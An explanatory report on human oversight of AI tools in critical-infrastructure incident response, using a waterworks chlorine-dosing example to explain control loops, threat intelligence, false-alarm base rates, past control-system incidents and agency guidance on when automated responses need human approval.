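# Human oversight of AI-generated threat intelligence in critical infrastructure incident response

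## Control systems, threat intelligence and response playbooks

Power stations, waterworks and factories use computers to control physical equipment, and the people who defend those computers depend on information about attackers. AI systems now produce some of that information by extracting details from reports, summarising them, matching them to a plant's equipment and inferring what an attacker may try next. Human oversight here means that people check this material before they rely on it, and that a named person decides whether a response is allowed to affect the equipment. The work involves both control engineers and security analysts, who have different habits and different ideas of what counts as damage.

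### One loop in a waterworks

Chlorine dosing is a simple example of a control system. A sensor called an analyser measures how much chlorine remains in the water flowing past it and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors according to a stored program. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the value engineers want the process to hold. If the set point is 1.0 milligram per litre and the reading falls to 0.8, the PLC calculates a faster speed for the dosing pump and sends the command. As more chlorine enters the water, the reading rises and the PLC slows the pump again. An operator in the control room monitors the reading and pump speed on a screen, and can change the set point from there or run the pump by hand.

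The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the device that acts on the process, such as a pump), working in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. Nobody approves each cycle individually. A plant run this way is heavily automated before anyone adds AI, and the debate over human approval concerns changes to the loop, not its ordinary running. A control-system change is any action that alters a controller's program, settings, operating mode or connection to the process, such as entering a new set point or cutting the link between a programmable logic controller (PLC) and its pump.

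Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). It includes door-access and building-heating systems, but the most relevant kind here is the industrial control system, which consists of the controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process.

An intruder can do harm without sending the pump a command. NIST's list of incidents includes altered alarm thresholds and false readings on operators' screens, which may hide a change or provoke a wrong response. An operator who sees a steady chlorine reading of 1.0 while the pump overdoses has no reason to step in, and a false reading of 0.3 could lead the operator to add chlorine that the water does not need.

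### The layers of a plant network

Engineers usually draw plant networks in layers, following the Purdue model. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, researchers at Purdue University created the model in the early 1990s to define good practice for connecting control systems with business networks. The table follows the version in the joint principles on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies. The waterworks column is an illustration.

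| Purdue level | What sits there | In the waterworks | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The dosing PLC | Small pre-trained models on some modern controllers, for example to detect local anomalies |
| 2: Local supervisory | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process | The dosing screen in the control room | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
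| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production systems and historians (databases of past readings) | The works' record of all readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise | Business IT | Office computers, email, the analysts' tools | Large language models (LLMs) and AI agents for business work; threat detection on combined OT and IT data |

An LLM is a model trained on text that produces text in response to a prompt, and an AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. Both typically belong in the office layers, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot directly reach a PLC at Level 1. If a plant follows this advice, the output of an AI tool that reads threat reports must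 cross several barriers before it can affect a pump.

Many plants have gaps in those barriers. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). Closing such a route is a boundary action, a defensive step at the edge of the control network that leaves the controllers untouched.

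### Safety first, secrecy last

Where a control failure can injure people within moments, engineers install a safety instrumented system, a separate, tested system that automatically brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed limit. It typically has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it is often independent of ordinary control so that a fault in one leaves the other working. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device. NIST associates safety instrumented systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A small waterworks may have only a cut-out that stops the dosing pump when the chlorine reading is high. Both devices act without human approval, but at a limit that engineers chose and tested beforehand for a known hazard.

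In OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with data or commands) and availability (the process keeps running), and then confidentiality. Office security usually begins with keeping data secret and correct. In the chlorine loop, for example, a stranger would learn little from reading the dosing log but could endanger everyone who drinks the water by changing the set point.

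Shutting down a plant is not a safe default either, because homes and hospitals depend on what it supplies. Many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Even a reboot, which is routine in an office, may be unacceptable. Manual operation is a limited fallback. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% of respondents to another SANS Institute survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

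Confidentiality still matters because network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams have lasting value to attackers, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. An AI tool needs these same documents to match a threat to a plant. The priority given to safety also applies to defensive measures, and NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

### What threat intelligence contains

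Threat intelligence is evaluated information about attackers, their methods and their targets, meant to inform defensive decisions. It comes in three kinds, which age at different speeds and support different decisions. On 19 August 2026, for example, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned operators that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs.

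Indicators are technical traces that a defender can search for, such as a network address, a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) or an unusual command. For this campaign, an indicator might be the fingerprint of one malicious script, or a connection to the dosing PLC from a machine that has never contacted it before. An analyst can search the logs for either one quickly. But any edit to a file changes its fingerprint, so the old one no longer matches. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as writing that AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools. Attackers will probably produce more variants as a result, which would make each fingerprint useful for less time.

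Descriptions of attackers' methods stay useful longer, because attackers have to change how they work to evade them. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers searched internet scanning platforms for exposed PLCs and disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. An engineer at the waterworks can therefore check whether the dosing PLC is reachable from the internet and which monitoring tools should be communicating with it.

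Assessments of who is attacking and why are judgements, and they are easily distorted when retold. The agencies did not identify these attackers. Yet Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* opens with the claim that the agencies blame Iranian hackers, then later states that they did not specify an origin. The mistake is understandable, since an attack on 30 Minnesota water systems the month before had shown signs of Iranian involvement. But an AI summary of the article could repeat either version.

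Security companies also make their own assessments. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that a group his company calls KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security, and the claim rests on the company's own research. An assessment like this can help a utility decide which plants to protect first, but it rarely helps an operator decide what to do in the next ten minutes.

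Organisations that use intelligence specific to control systems seem to act on it. The SANS Institute found them more likely to change their defensive priorities and improve their detection rules, though it also found that too many programmes collect threat data without acting on it. Just over half of the organisations in its data had a response plan written for control systems, compared with roughly 70% of those that both used such intelligence and worked under regulation. These findings are associations, and a well-funded, regulated utility is likely to have both the plan and the intelligence, whichever came first.

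### Playbooks and the people who use them

A playbook is a response procedure written and tested before an incident, with its trigger, steps, owners and stopping conditions. A playbook for suspected tampering with chlorine dosing, for example, lets people settle hard questions before an attack, such as who may stop the pump and how long the stored water will last. Plants have growing reason to prepare. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that a third of industrial organisations reported OT incidents in 2026, after the largest single-year jump the SANS Institute has recorded.

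Five roles recur in such procedures, though job titles vary:

- The security analyst reads intelligence and alerts, and judges whether an attack is under way.
- The control engineer knows the PLC's program and can predict what a change will do to the process.
- The control-room operator runs the process minute by minute and is often best placed to notice that a reading makes no sense.
- The shift supervisor is responsible for the plant during that shift.
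- The incident lead coordinates the response, keeps the priorities straight and deals with management and outside agencies.

For each kind of step, the playbook names one of them, or a manager above them, as the approver, who has the authority to permit or refuse it. For a change to dosing, the approver might be the shift supervisor, acting on the control engineer's advice.

NIST's minimum cybersecurity team similarly combines disciplines, with a control engineer and an operator alongside IT, security and management staff. In practice, these disciplines often work separately. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, 74% had not integrated their IT and OT security operations, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). At small utilities,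 by contrast, one person may hold several of the five roles, so the playbook has to specify which decisions still need someone else. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, chief executive of the security firm iCounter, described a water utility with one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs.

### From report to recorded step

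The August warning can be followed through the waterworks as a chain of seven links. The details are invented.

1. A report arrives. The analyst receives the warning, perhaps as an AI-written summary.
2. The analyst checks it against the agencies' own text and strikes out a line that blames Iran.
3. The analyst and the control engineer match it to the plant. The dosing PLC is a Siemens S7, and a contractor's remote connection reaches it.
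4. The match changes a playbook. An unexplained connection to that PLC becomes a trigger, and closing the contractor's access becomes the opening step.
5. An incident starts. At two in the morning, monitoring software flags such a connection while the chlorine reading drifts.
6. A person approves a step. The incident lead permits the closing of remote access, and the shift supervisor decides separately whether to switch dosing to manual.
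7. The operator records each step, with the time, the approver and the information behind the decision.

AI is now used at several of these links, most visibly for detection at the fifth, but estimates of how widely differ. In a Takepoint Research survey, 33.8% of respondents reported using AI to detect threats, 24.5% to support security analysts and 22.2% for incident response and triage, according to Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Only 5.0% had AI agents in production for OT security. Honeywell's benchmark report for the same year put AI-enabled threat detection at 72%, with 23% reporting that it operated autonomously or agentically, according to Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years*.

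Vendors paid for both surveys, and the wide gap between their results suggests that they sampled different populations or defined AI differently. In both, most of this AI assists people rather than acting alone. Neither survey gives separate figures for reading and summarising threat reports, the first steps in the chain, which fall somewhere within analyst support. Much of that use may be informal. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) found that, among security operations centres in general, 79% use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

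Human oversight at the sixth link can take two forms. With a human in the loop, a step waits until a person approves it. For example, the software proposes closing the contractor's access and waits for the incident lead to agree. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the same example, the software closes the access at once, and the analyst can reopen it. A plant can use one arrangement for boundary actions and the other for its controllers.

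The common rule is that a person decides on control-system changes, using information from AI. Dean Parsons, an instructor at the SANS Institute, gave an early version of this rule in an undated article that draws on a 2023 survey. He supported using AI to detect threats and inform incident response, but advised against letting it block network activity or engineering software, because a false alarm could stop a legitimate engineering or safety action.

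The rule is good practice, but not every plant follows it. In the SANS Institute's survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Help Net Security reported that 26% of the AI deployments already in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, and that respondents did not know whether another 26% could. The tools with write access are mostly for running the process rather than for threat intelligence, but they still give software a path to the controllers.

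## Why automatic changes to control systems are often withheld

Many plants let software detect attacks but do not let it change a controller by itself. Most of their reasons come from control engineering and are older than AI. Routine IT work has disrupted plants for decades, and those accidents are relevant because an automatic response would rely on the same few actions: scanning a network, installing an update, cutting a connection or writing a new value to a controller. AI caused none of the accidents described below, so they show what a poorly chosen action can do to a plant but not how often an AI system would choose one.

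### Effects that outlast the command

If office security software wrongly quarantines a laptop, the user loses an hour or two until an administrator releases it. A mistaken change to a control system may do physical harm that restoring the setting can't undo. Suppose software at the waterworks wrongly concludes that an attacker has lowered the chlorine set point, and raises it from 1.0 to 3.0 milligrams per litre. An operator who notices twenty minutes later can restore the setting, but overdosed water may already have entered the mains. Other processes allow less time. A valve that closes too fast on a full pipe can send a pressure surge back along it, which may burst the pipe before anyone has read the alarm.

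The danger of an automatic change depends on how far the process can move before someone notices and corrects it. Many changes are harmless, such as a set point that is 0.05 too high for ten minutes. But CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

### What the network data leaves out

The right action also depends on what the process is doing at that moment. After heavy rain, river water often carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so an operator may raise the chlorine set point. An intruder with the operator's password could send the same command. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the command, such as the weather, a call from the laboratory, or a line in the shift log.

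Similarly, the effect of stopping the dosing pump depends on how much treated water is in reserve. With a full tank, the works can stop dosing and shut off the flow for an hour while people investigate. But if the tank is nearly empty at breakfast time, stopping the pump means either sending out under-treated water or cutting off the town.

Giving a monitoring tool more plant data, such as the tank level, would narrow the gap in its information, but some facts never reach a database. A technician may have closed a valve by hand, or taken the analyser out of the water to clean it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. Software that acts before anyone can make that check relies only on the data it was given.

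### Cutting off a controller

Disconnecting a suspect machine is a common first step in office incident response because it stops an intruder from using the machine to reach others. But when a programmable logic controller (PLC) for a dosing pump is disconnected, it usually keeps running its stored program with the last set point it received. Operators can no longer see its readings or change the dose from the control room, so someone has to walk to the pump. If the intruder has already altered the program, the altered program keeps running unmonitored.

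Controllers may also depend on one another. Suppose the dosing PLC receives water flow readings from a second PLC at the intake and sets the pump speed to match. If the link fails, the dosing PLC might hold the last value, switch to a default or stop, depending on how an engineer programmed it. If it holds the last value and the real flow then halves, each litre gets twice the intended dose until the chlorine analyser detects the error.

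In June 1999, a steel fuel pipeline ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight other people. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that a computer failure just beforehand had locked out the central control room, so technicians could not relieve the pressure. Nobody had isolated the system as a defensive measure, but software that cuts a control room's connection at the wrong moment would also prevent technicians from intervening.

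### Traffic that old devices cannot handle

A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones reply. Office computers handle these messages without trouble. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, described what happened when people used ping sweeps and similar tests on control networks.

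In one case, a network sweep reached a system that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller had been in standby, swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be standing out of reach. In another case, a sweep to list the equipment in a chip factory caused a production system to hang, which destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third, a gas utility ordered a security test of its office network, and the testers strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

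Duggan gave several reasons for this fragility. Control equipment stays in service far longer than office equipment, so its processors are often generations behind and easy to overload. It may also be on a slow network that a scan can flood. A device that only receives a few kinds of message can also have programming errors that go unnoticed for years, until a scanner sends it something unusual. The accounts are short and omit sites and dates, so they cannot show how common such failures were or how well current equipment would withstand a scan.

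On 19 August 2006, both pumps that circulated water through the Unit 3 reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007) later notified plant owners that the pumps' electronic controllers had stopped responding and that a programmable logic controller (PLC) in the water-treatment equipment had failed at the same time. All three were connected to the same plant network. The operators had to switch the pump controllers' power off and on, reset them and restart the drives.

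The plant's owner blamed excessive network traffic but could not identify its source. According to the notice passage reproduced in *Ethernet PLC and VFD Crash Vulnerability Causes Nuclear Plant Scram* (2007), the failing PLC might have disabled the pump controllers, or traffic from elsewhere might have disabled both the PLC and the controllers. In a letter that July, NRC (2007) ruled out a cyber attack with confidence, because the control network had no physical or electrical connection to networks reaching outside the plant, and confirmed that every safety-related system had worked as designed. So ordinary traffic on an internal network was enough to stop two large pumps.

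An automatic defence can create this hazard while still investigating. A tool that probes a suspect PLC to confirm an alert sends the sort of unexpected messages Duggan warned about. As safer alternatives, he suggested reading the address tables in network switches, tracing cables, listening passively to existing traffic, or scanning a duplicate system. An AI tool that works only from copies of traffic and logs avoids the problem, which is one reason plants are more willing to automate detection than response.

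### Updates with unexpected reach

On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which managed technology for the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, updated software on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the new software synchronised data between the two. According to Krebs, when the computer restarted after the update, it also reset the data on the control system. Unit 2 shut down automatically and stayed offline for 48 hours.

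A company spokeswoman told Krebs that technicians knew the two networks could communicate in both directions. The company had discovered the connection while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet fixed it. The engineer did not know that the software would synchronise the two networks, or that restarting one machine would reset the other. Engineers later removed the network connections between the affected servers.

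Accounts of the final step differ. Krebs wrote that safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in cooling water. But the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes a real drop, after the reactor lost its supply of feedwater, the water that replaces what boils away. The plant was still investigating the cause, and the notice does not mention software. The notice gives measured water levels far below the shutdown point, so it is more likely that the reset disturbed the feedwater equipment and the level then fell. On either account, a competent person doing a routine job could not see its effect on the reactor from the machine in front of them. Automatic response software with the same incomplete information would have had the same problem.

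The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a new detection file to its monitoring software on Windows computers around the world. The file needed 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

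Most PLCs do not run Windows, so the faulty CrowdStrike file could not have crashed them. But operator screens, databases of past readings and engineers' workstations often do, and losing them can leave operators unable to see what the process is doing while it continues to run. The outage also shows how far a mistake in a defensive product can spread when the product acts everywhere at once. An engineer who makes a bad change to one PLC has only one plant area to fix. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages, and the same precaution makes sense for any automatic response.

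### A controller that no longer matches its tests

Engineers justify running a hazardous process with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by tests, that the equipment keeps the risk acceptably low. The argument applies to a particular program and its settings. If software changes either during an incident, the plant may keep running well, but nobody has shown that the protection still works.

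Restoring a clean backup can make a control system unsafe. Suppose a waterworks limits its dosing pump's speed so that chlorine can rise by at most 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) each minute. A separate cut-out stops the pump when chlorine reaches 3.0 mg/L, but the analyser and cut-out together take two minutes to react, so the level can reach 3.4 mg/L, just below the works' ceiling of 3.5 mg/L. An automatic response then detects unexplained changes in the PLC and restores an old backup. The backup contains no malicious code, but it predates the speed limit and lets the pump run twice as fast. Chlorine can now rise by 0.8 mg/L during those two minutes and reach 3.8 mg/L, which is above the ceiling even though the cut-out works as before.

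A control engineer might remember the speed limit or look it up in the change records. Plants normally require that kind of review before anyone modifies a controller, and an automatic change skips it unless someone has reviewed and tested that exact change beforehand. AI also complicates certification. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that connecting one to a control network inevitably creates new ways for the system to fail. The plant then has to cover those failures in its safety and incident procedures.

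### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

These hazards are more serious because automatic changes would often be mistaken. Real attacks on any one plant are rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

Take a plant whose staff and systems send 20,000 legitimate writes a year to its controllers, a write being a command that changes a stored value. A detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them. The plant also suffers one real attack a year, which the detector catches with 95% probability. These figures are invented, and they give:

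- false alarms: 20,000 × 0.005 = 100 a year
- real attacks caught: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a year on average
- share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (100 + 0.95) = 0.94%

The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of legitimate writes, but fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Its alerts might still be useful, since an analyst can investigate two alarms a week. If it blocked every write it flagged, it would stop about a hundred legitimate commands a year and probably one attack.

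Changing one figure at a time shows which improvements help.

| Invented case | False alarms a year | Attacks caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 0.95 | 0.94% |
| Detector catches every attack | 100 | 1 | 0.99% |
| Ten attacks a year | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 10 | 0.95 | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.005% | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

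Catching every attack would barely change the probability that a given alarm is real. Cutting false alarms helps far more, but even a hundredfold reduction leaves that probability at roughly one half. Reliable threat intelligence can also help, because when attackers are known to be targeting the plant's model of PLC, an attack is more likely and each alarm deserves more weight.

A second check also helps, provided it uses different evidence. Suppose the analyst phones the person who supposedly sent each flagged command, and the call clears 99 of the 100 false alarms but also wrongly clears one in ten detected attacks. That leaves one false alarm and an average of 0.855 real ones, so about 46% of the remaining alarms are real. An approver who sees only these cases and approves every one should still expect to be wrong about half the time. Whether to act on those odds depends on how the harm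 of a wrong step compares with the harm of a missed attack.

The calculation assumes false alarms are spread evenly over the year, but they probably cluster around unusual work, such as repairs, start-ups and emergencies, when commands look least like the normal pattern. Blocking a legitimate command could also do the most damage at these times.

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, which is the comparison made here. They also say that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, so sending every alarm to a person carries risk too. Parsons, in *ICS/OT Cybersecurity & AI*, extends his warning about automatic blocking to tools that use no AI, but he bases it on experience rather than figures. Published false-alarm rates from working plants would strengthen his case, or possibly weaken it, because a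 detector on a quiet network with very regular traffic might have a rate well below 0.5%.

### Protection that already acts alone

Plants already let machines take drastic action without human approval. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a power line and, when the readings indicate a fault, signals a circuit breaker to open, often within a fraction of a second. Safety instrumented systems shut down chemical processes similarly. A general rule against automatic action looks inconsistent if engineers trust these devices to stop a plant.

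In the Hatch shutdown, the trusted automatic systems acted at water levels that engineers had chosen in advance. The reactor shut down when the water fell to 3 inches above a fixed reference mark on the level gauge. When it fell to 35 inches below the mark, two backup cooling systems started and restored the level. The lowest level was about 60 inches below the mark, which left about 90 inches of water above the top of the fuel. The NRC reported that operators also took manual control of one backup system when its flow began to oscillate, and the oscillations died down.

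A safety device that responds to low water in a reactor only has to check whether the water level has crossed a limit. Low water endangers the reactor whether an attacker, a software update or a broken pump caused it. An AI system that judges whether a command is malicious has to infer someone's intention from indirect signs, and it can be wrong even when every measurement is correct.

Fixed limits are also much easier to test. An engineer can feed a relay a current just below its limit and then one just above, and confirm that it trips only on the second. A learned model may use hundreds of inputs, which can combine in far more ways than anyone can test, and the dangerous combinations are rare in its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the difficulty of capturing such safety-related cases as a data problem for industrial AI. A model's accuracy may also decline when the plant changes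 its process, and an LLM can give different answers to the same input because its developers usually build in some randomness. The agencies therefore advise against using LLMs for safety decisions.

A protective relay opens one particular breaker, and engineers have studied how that affects the network. An AI agent that can block commands, restore backups and isolate PLCs could combine these actions in a way that nobody has studied.

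Fixed protection still makes mistakes. In the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault, which helped the outage spread. Unnecessary shutdowns are also expensive. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that a nuclear plant's owner might pay about $1 million a day for replacement power, and that each automatic shutdown puts demands on safety systems that could fail. Engineers accept these drawbacks because they can estimate them and compare them with the hazard the protection is meant to prevent. They might come to trust a narrow AI function in the same way if it were tested well enough, but a general ability to respond to attacks would be very hard to test that way.

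A rule does not qualify for automatic use just because it is simple and fixed. "Block every write from an unfamiliar computer" is easy to test as software, but an unfamiliar computer is not in itself a physical danger. It may be a spare laptop that an engineer is using because the usual one crashed.

### Triton and the last line of defence

The safety instrumented system cannot be relied on to catch every bad automatic decision, because attackers can compromise it. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. From there they used malware, now known as Triton, that could read and rewrite the controllers' programs and place hidden code in their memory.

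The malware could change the Triconex controllers because someone had left their physical key switches in the position that allows programming. The intruders gave themselves away by mistake in August 2017, when some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down safely. FireEye, the security firm that investigated the attack and described it that December, concluded that the intruders had probably not meant to cause a shutdown. They seem to have been developing the ability to cause physical damage. With control of the safety controllers, they could have blocked a necessary shutdown or triggered an unnecessary one.

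Triton did not involve AI, and the safety controllers brought the plant to a safe state. But a safety system that an intruder can reprogram may not protect the plant from a wrong automatic change, and the software is most likely to make such a change during an attack. The incident is also a reason not to give response software any access to safety controllers, because an intruder who took over the software would gain that access. Engineers can keep the key switch in its running position and remove the key, so that someone has to go to the cabinet to reprogram the controller. They can also install protection that has no program to alter, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure regardless of what the controllers do.

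## Deciding what the AI may read, recommend and do

An AI tool at a plant might do anything from summarising a threat report to stopping a pump. Operators need to decide before an incident how much of that range to allow, because they won't have time to negotiate access during one. The Triton attack is a reason to bar response software from the safety controllers, but operators would still have to decide about most of the range.

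### Five steps of authority

The table divides the range into five steps, using the waterworks as the example. Each step needs more access than the one above it, and a mistake generally does more harm and takes longer to undo.

| What the AI does | Example | Usual approval | Cost of a wrong action | How people reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads exported data | Compares a threat report with a copy of the equipment list | A manager approves the tool and its data once | Leaked plant documents, or a false summary that someone believes | Cut off the tool's access; nobody can recall a leak |
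| Recommends | Proposes closing a contractor's remote access | A person accepts or rejects each recommendation | Wasted time, or a bad decision if nobody checks | Discard it before anyone acts |
| Acts on office IT | Quarantines a laptop | Advance approval for listed minor actions; a person approves the rest | A user loses an hour or two of work | Release the laptop |
| Takes boundary actions | Closes a contractor's remote access | Advance approval for listed connections; otherwise the incident lead decides | No outside help or data while the connection is closed | Reopen the connection by a tested procedure |
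| Makes control-system changes | Stops the dosing PLC | The named approver decides each time, with the control engineer's advice | Unsafe water, damaged equipment or injury | Restore the setting, perhaps by hand at the pump; physical effects may remain |

Even read-only access carries some risk, because the tool needs plant documents that would also be useful to attackers. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that a model trained on process readings may retain them in statistical form for longer than the plant otherwise would. They advise operators to find out where a vendor stores plant data and to set rules on whether the vendor may train on it.

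An action's place in the table depends on what it affects at a particular plant. Disabling a stolen password is an office action if the password opens only an email account. If the works uses one user directory for both email and the control room, the same step could lock an operator out of the dosing screen, and it needs the approval of a control-system change. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, advises plants to keep the two login systems apart and to maintain emergency accounts for operators. (Zero trust means checking identity and context at each request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.)

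Remote connections need the same scrutiny. Closing a contractor's link does not affect the controllers, but the plant may also run a distant pumping station over a link that looks much the same on the firewall. Closing that link would stop commands from reaching the station. Engineers therefore have to review each connection before they let software close any of them.

### What the agencies advise

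CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published joint principles on AI in OT in December 2025. The agencies say that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible but false answer. This advice covers only safety decisions, so it does not apply to an LLM that summarises threat reports for an analyst.

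In the principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell operators to limit, rather than forbid, AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Where an AI system does update control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the process to trigger a human decision. Where the AI only makes recommendations, they suggest sending these through the plant's existing procedure for reviewing changes.

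Two further recommendations concern the plant's design. Data should flow out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving that system persistent access back in. Every process that uses AI also needs a way to run without it, on traditional automation or by hand, with thresholds for switching over. For instance, if an AI tool that suggests chlorine set points fails, the PLC can hold the last approved value while the ordinary control loop continues. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so a manual fallback needs regular practice.

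The document states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations. A plant may still have binding duties under other rules.

Software that responds automatically to attacks is older than LLMs. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform applies a predefined playbook when it detects a suspicious event, for example by quarantining a computer, blocking traffic or revoking a password. It usually relies on alerts from a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects and analyses logs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), published by ASD's ACSC with CISA and other partners, says that SOAR matches the speed of automated attacks and frees staff for harder problems, but that a badly configured platform can flag normal behaviour as an attack and disrupt services.

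According to the platform guidance, SOAR is therefore usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team. In the version for executives, ASD's ACSC also recommends getting the alerts right before considering automating the response. Getting them right takes at least several weeks of recording normal activity, and if an intruder is already inside during that time, the platform may treat the intruder's activity as normal.

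CISA's zero trust guide, which covers control systems directly, leaves isolation to people. A response plan should state when and where to disconnect systems and which pre-authorised staff may do it. CISA warns that rapid changes can be risky in OT and that aggressive isolation can itself lead to a safety incident or a shutdown. The right response also depends on what the intruder has reached. A plant might accept the financial loss of shutting down if its safety network is compromised, but keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation. Where security software can block activity, CISA wants engineers to define narrowly what it may block so that it does not interfere with operators or safety-critical processes.

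ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA and others on 1 May 2026. It concentrates on IT environments and refers readers to the joint principles for OT. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. Its examples of actions that need approval include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and they should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

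### When acting without approval pays

A short calculation can weigh those factors for a single action. Suppose an alarm sounds, and software can either act at once or wait for the approver. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If it is real, acting at once avoids the harm that the attack would do during the wait, which is L. If the alarm is false, acting at once causes harm that the approver would have prevented, which is C. Averaged over many such alarms, acting at once gains p × L and loses (1 − p) × C. The software should act without approval only if:

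p × L > (1 − p) × C

The same condition, written as p > C ÷ (L + C), gives a break-even probability for each action. L includes only the harm that the action would prevent during the wait for approval, so it can be small even for a serious attack if the approver answers the phone in two minutes.

Suppose an alarm about an outside address connecting to the works' remote-access gateway has a 0.94% chance of being real, like a typical alarm in the earlier false-alarm example. Blocking the address wrongly would cost a contractor an hour's work, say $200. If the intruder is real, waiting half an hour might mean rebuilding several workstations, say $50,000. Blocking at once saves 0.0094 × $50,000 = $470 on average and costs 0.9906 × $200 = $198, so it is worth doing even though more than 99 in 100 such alarms are false.

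By contrast, wrongly stopping the dosing controller when the treated-water tank is nearly empty might cost $400,000. If the attack is real, the high-chlorine cut-out already limits the overdose, so stopping the controller ten minutes sooner might avoid only $100,000 of harm. The software would therefore need to estimate at least an 80% chance of a real attack before stopping the controller. The table adds some variations, all with invented figures.

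| Invented case | p | L | C | Break-even p | Act at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | 0.94% | $50,000 | $200 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Same, but the intruder soon switches address | 0.94% | $10,000 | $200 | 2.0% | No |
| Stop the dosing PLC, tank nearly empty | 0.94% | $100,000 | $400,000 | 80% | No |
| Same, with a second sensor confirming the alarm | 50% | $100,000 | $400,000 | 80% | No |
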